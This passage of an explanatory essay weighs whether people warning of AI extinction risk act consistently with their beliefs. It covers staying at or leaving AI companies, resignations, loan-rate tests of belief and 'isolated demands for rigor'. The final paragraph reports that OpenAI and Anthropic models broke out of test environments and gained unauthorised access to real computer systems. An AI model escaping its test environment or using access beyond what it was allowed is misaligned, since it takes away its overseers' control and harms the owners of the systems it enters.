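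We can test whether people mean this reply by asking what they would do if others did stop. Someone who builds only because rivals do should support rules that bind all of them, say in advance what would make them stop, and accept outside checks. Amodei's call for legislation therefore counts in his favour. Karpf says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk also responded well to Amodei's proposal to slow down. If they meant it, each of them has less reason to claim the others would never stop. Companies that did not agree and rivals abroad would still be a problem.

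### Should careful people stay inside AI companies?

Employees who stay often have a different reason, which is that if everyone who worries about extinction left, people who don't would make the decisions. Bengio grants that staff have information and resources that outsiders lack, but in October he told them to leave if they "truly prioritize safety". He thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to release.

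Whether staying helps depends on the job. An employee who tests models for dangerous behaviour may stop a bad release. One who makes the models more capable, as Coxon did, needs to show that their presence makes the company more careful. Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying only to make their own part of it safe. That attitude can justify almost any job, so an employee who stays for the sake of safety should be able to name a decision they have influenced, or one that would make them resign.

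Insiders can also make a warning more credible. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, while Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached six million. paddo attributes the difference to the current employees who backed Coxon. That can't be the whole explanation, since AI had become far more capable and more prominent in the meantime. But Hubinger's words would surely have been less credible if he had left years earlier.

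People who leave the companies can still work in the field. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he would like some of the people who leave to work on such projects. He therefore also has a stake in whether people leave, though that doesn't make his advice wrong.

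### Would worried people act more drastically?

Some critics turn the accusation around and say that people who really expected extinction would do more than write essays. Some of the people they accuse have done more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

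More extreme action would make sense only if it worked and was morally acceptable. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone can also think that sabotage is wrong, or that it would discredit their cause and leave the AI companies in place. If drastic action wouldn't help, their restraint doesn't show that they doubt the danger. Aikin discusses a similar charge of inconsistency against Noam Chomsky, whose savings included shares in industries he condemned, and who asked in response whether he was supposed to live in a cabin in Montana.

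Money seems a better test of belief than sabotage. But someone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years still has reason to save for retirement, because they have a 90% chance of being alive then. Betting against the stock market wouldn't help them much either, because nobody can collect after extinction, and markets might keep rising until shortly before it.

Borrowing is more promising, since nobody has to repay a loan after the world ends. Suppose a person would normally pay up to 4% a year for a ten-year loan that they repay all at once. With a 10% chance of extinction before then, the highest rate they should accept is

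1.04 / 0.9^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 5.1%.

A difference of about one percentage point would hardly show in anyone's behaviour. For someone who is 99% sure of extinction within ten years, the same calculation gives 65%. If they turned down a loan at 10%, we could reasonably ask why. They might answer that they have nothing they want to buy, or that they couldn't bear the debt if they were wrong.

Some people accuse employees who stay of being insincere and those who resign of being part of a publicity campaign. If either choice counts as proof of bad faith, these critics are no longer using behaviour as evidence. After Coxon left, skeptics pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, but anyone who wants the public to hear a warning will try to arrange coverage.

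### Isolated demands for rigor

A person can also be inconsistent in how much proof they ask for. In a 2014 blog post, Scott Alexander warned against "isolated demands for rigor", which means holding a claim you dislike to a very strict standard that you don't apply to claims you like. Applied evenly, that standard would also rule out much of what you believe, even though it may sound admirable on its own.

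Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, and he also sees a 25% chance that things will go very badly. Both forecasts are one man's judgement about an unprecedented technology. An investor who repeats the forecast about cures but rejects the 25% as unscientific is making an isolated demand for rigor. A campaigner who quotes the 25% but calls the cures hype is doing the same, unless they can explain why Amodei should be more reliable about one forecast than the other.

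A good way to expose such a demand is to state the standard without mentioning AI and then apply it elsewhere. If governments should act only when they know how often a disaster happens, they should not have set safety rules for the first nuclear reactors. Bengio writes in his letter that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Applied to everyone, that standard would also forbid LawZero's AI unless its risk of catastrophe were exactly zero.

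A stricter standard is sometimes justified because a mistake would cost more. A precaution that would prevent a disaster entirely is worth taking if

p > C / L,

where p is the chance of the disaster without the precaution, C is what the precaution costs and L is the loss it would prevent. If safety tests cost a thousandth of the loss, a 0.1% risk is enough to justify them. If a ban costs a tenth of the loss, the risk has to be above 10%. So a person can accept rough evidence as a reason for testing AI and demand much better evidence for a ban, provided they would treat a new drug or a virus experiment in the same way.

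It also helps to ask people in advance what evidence would change their mind. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune. Suppose a skeptic said in 2024 that an incident like this would worry them, but now says that only an attack that killed many people would. They may have learned something that makes the break-outs less alarming, such as how easily people stopped them. If they can't name any such reason, they have probably raised the standard to protect their conclusion.
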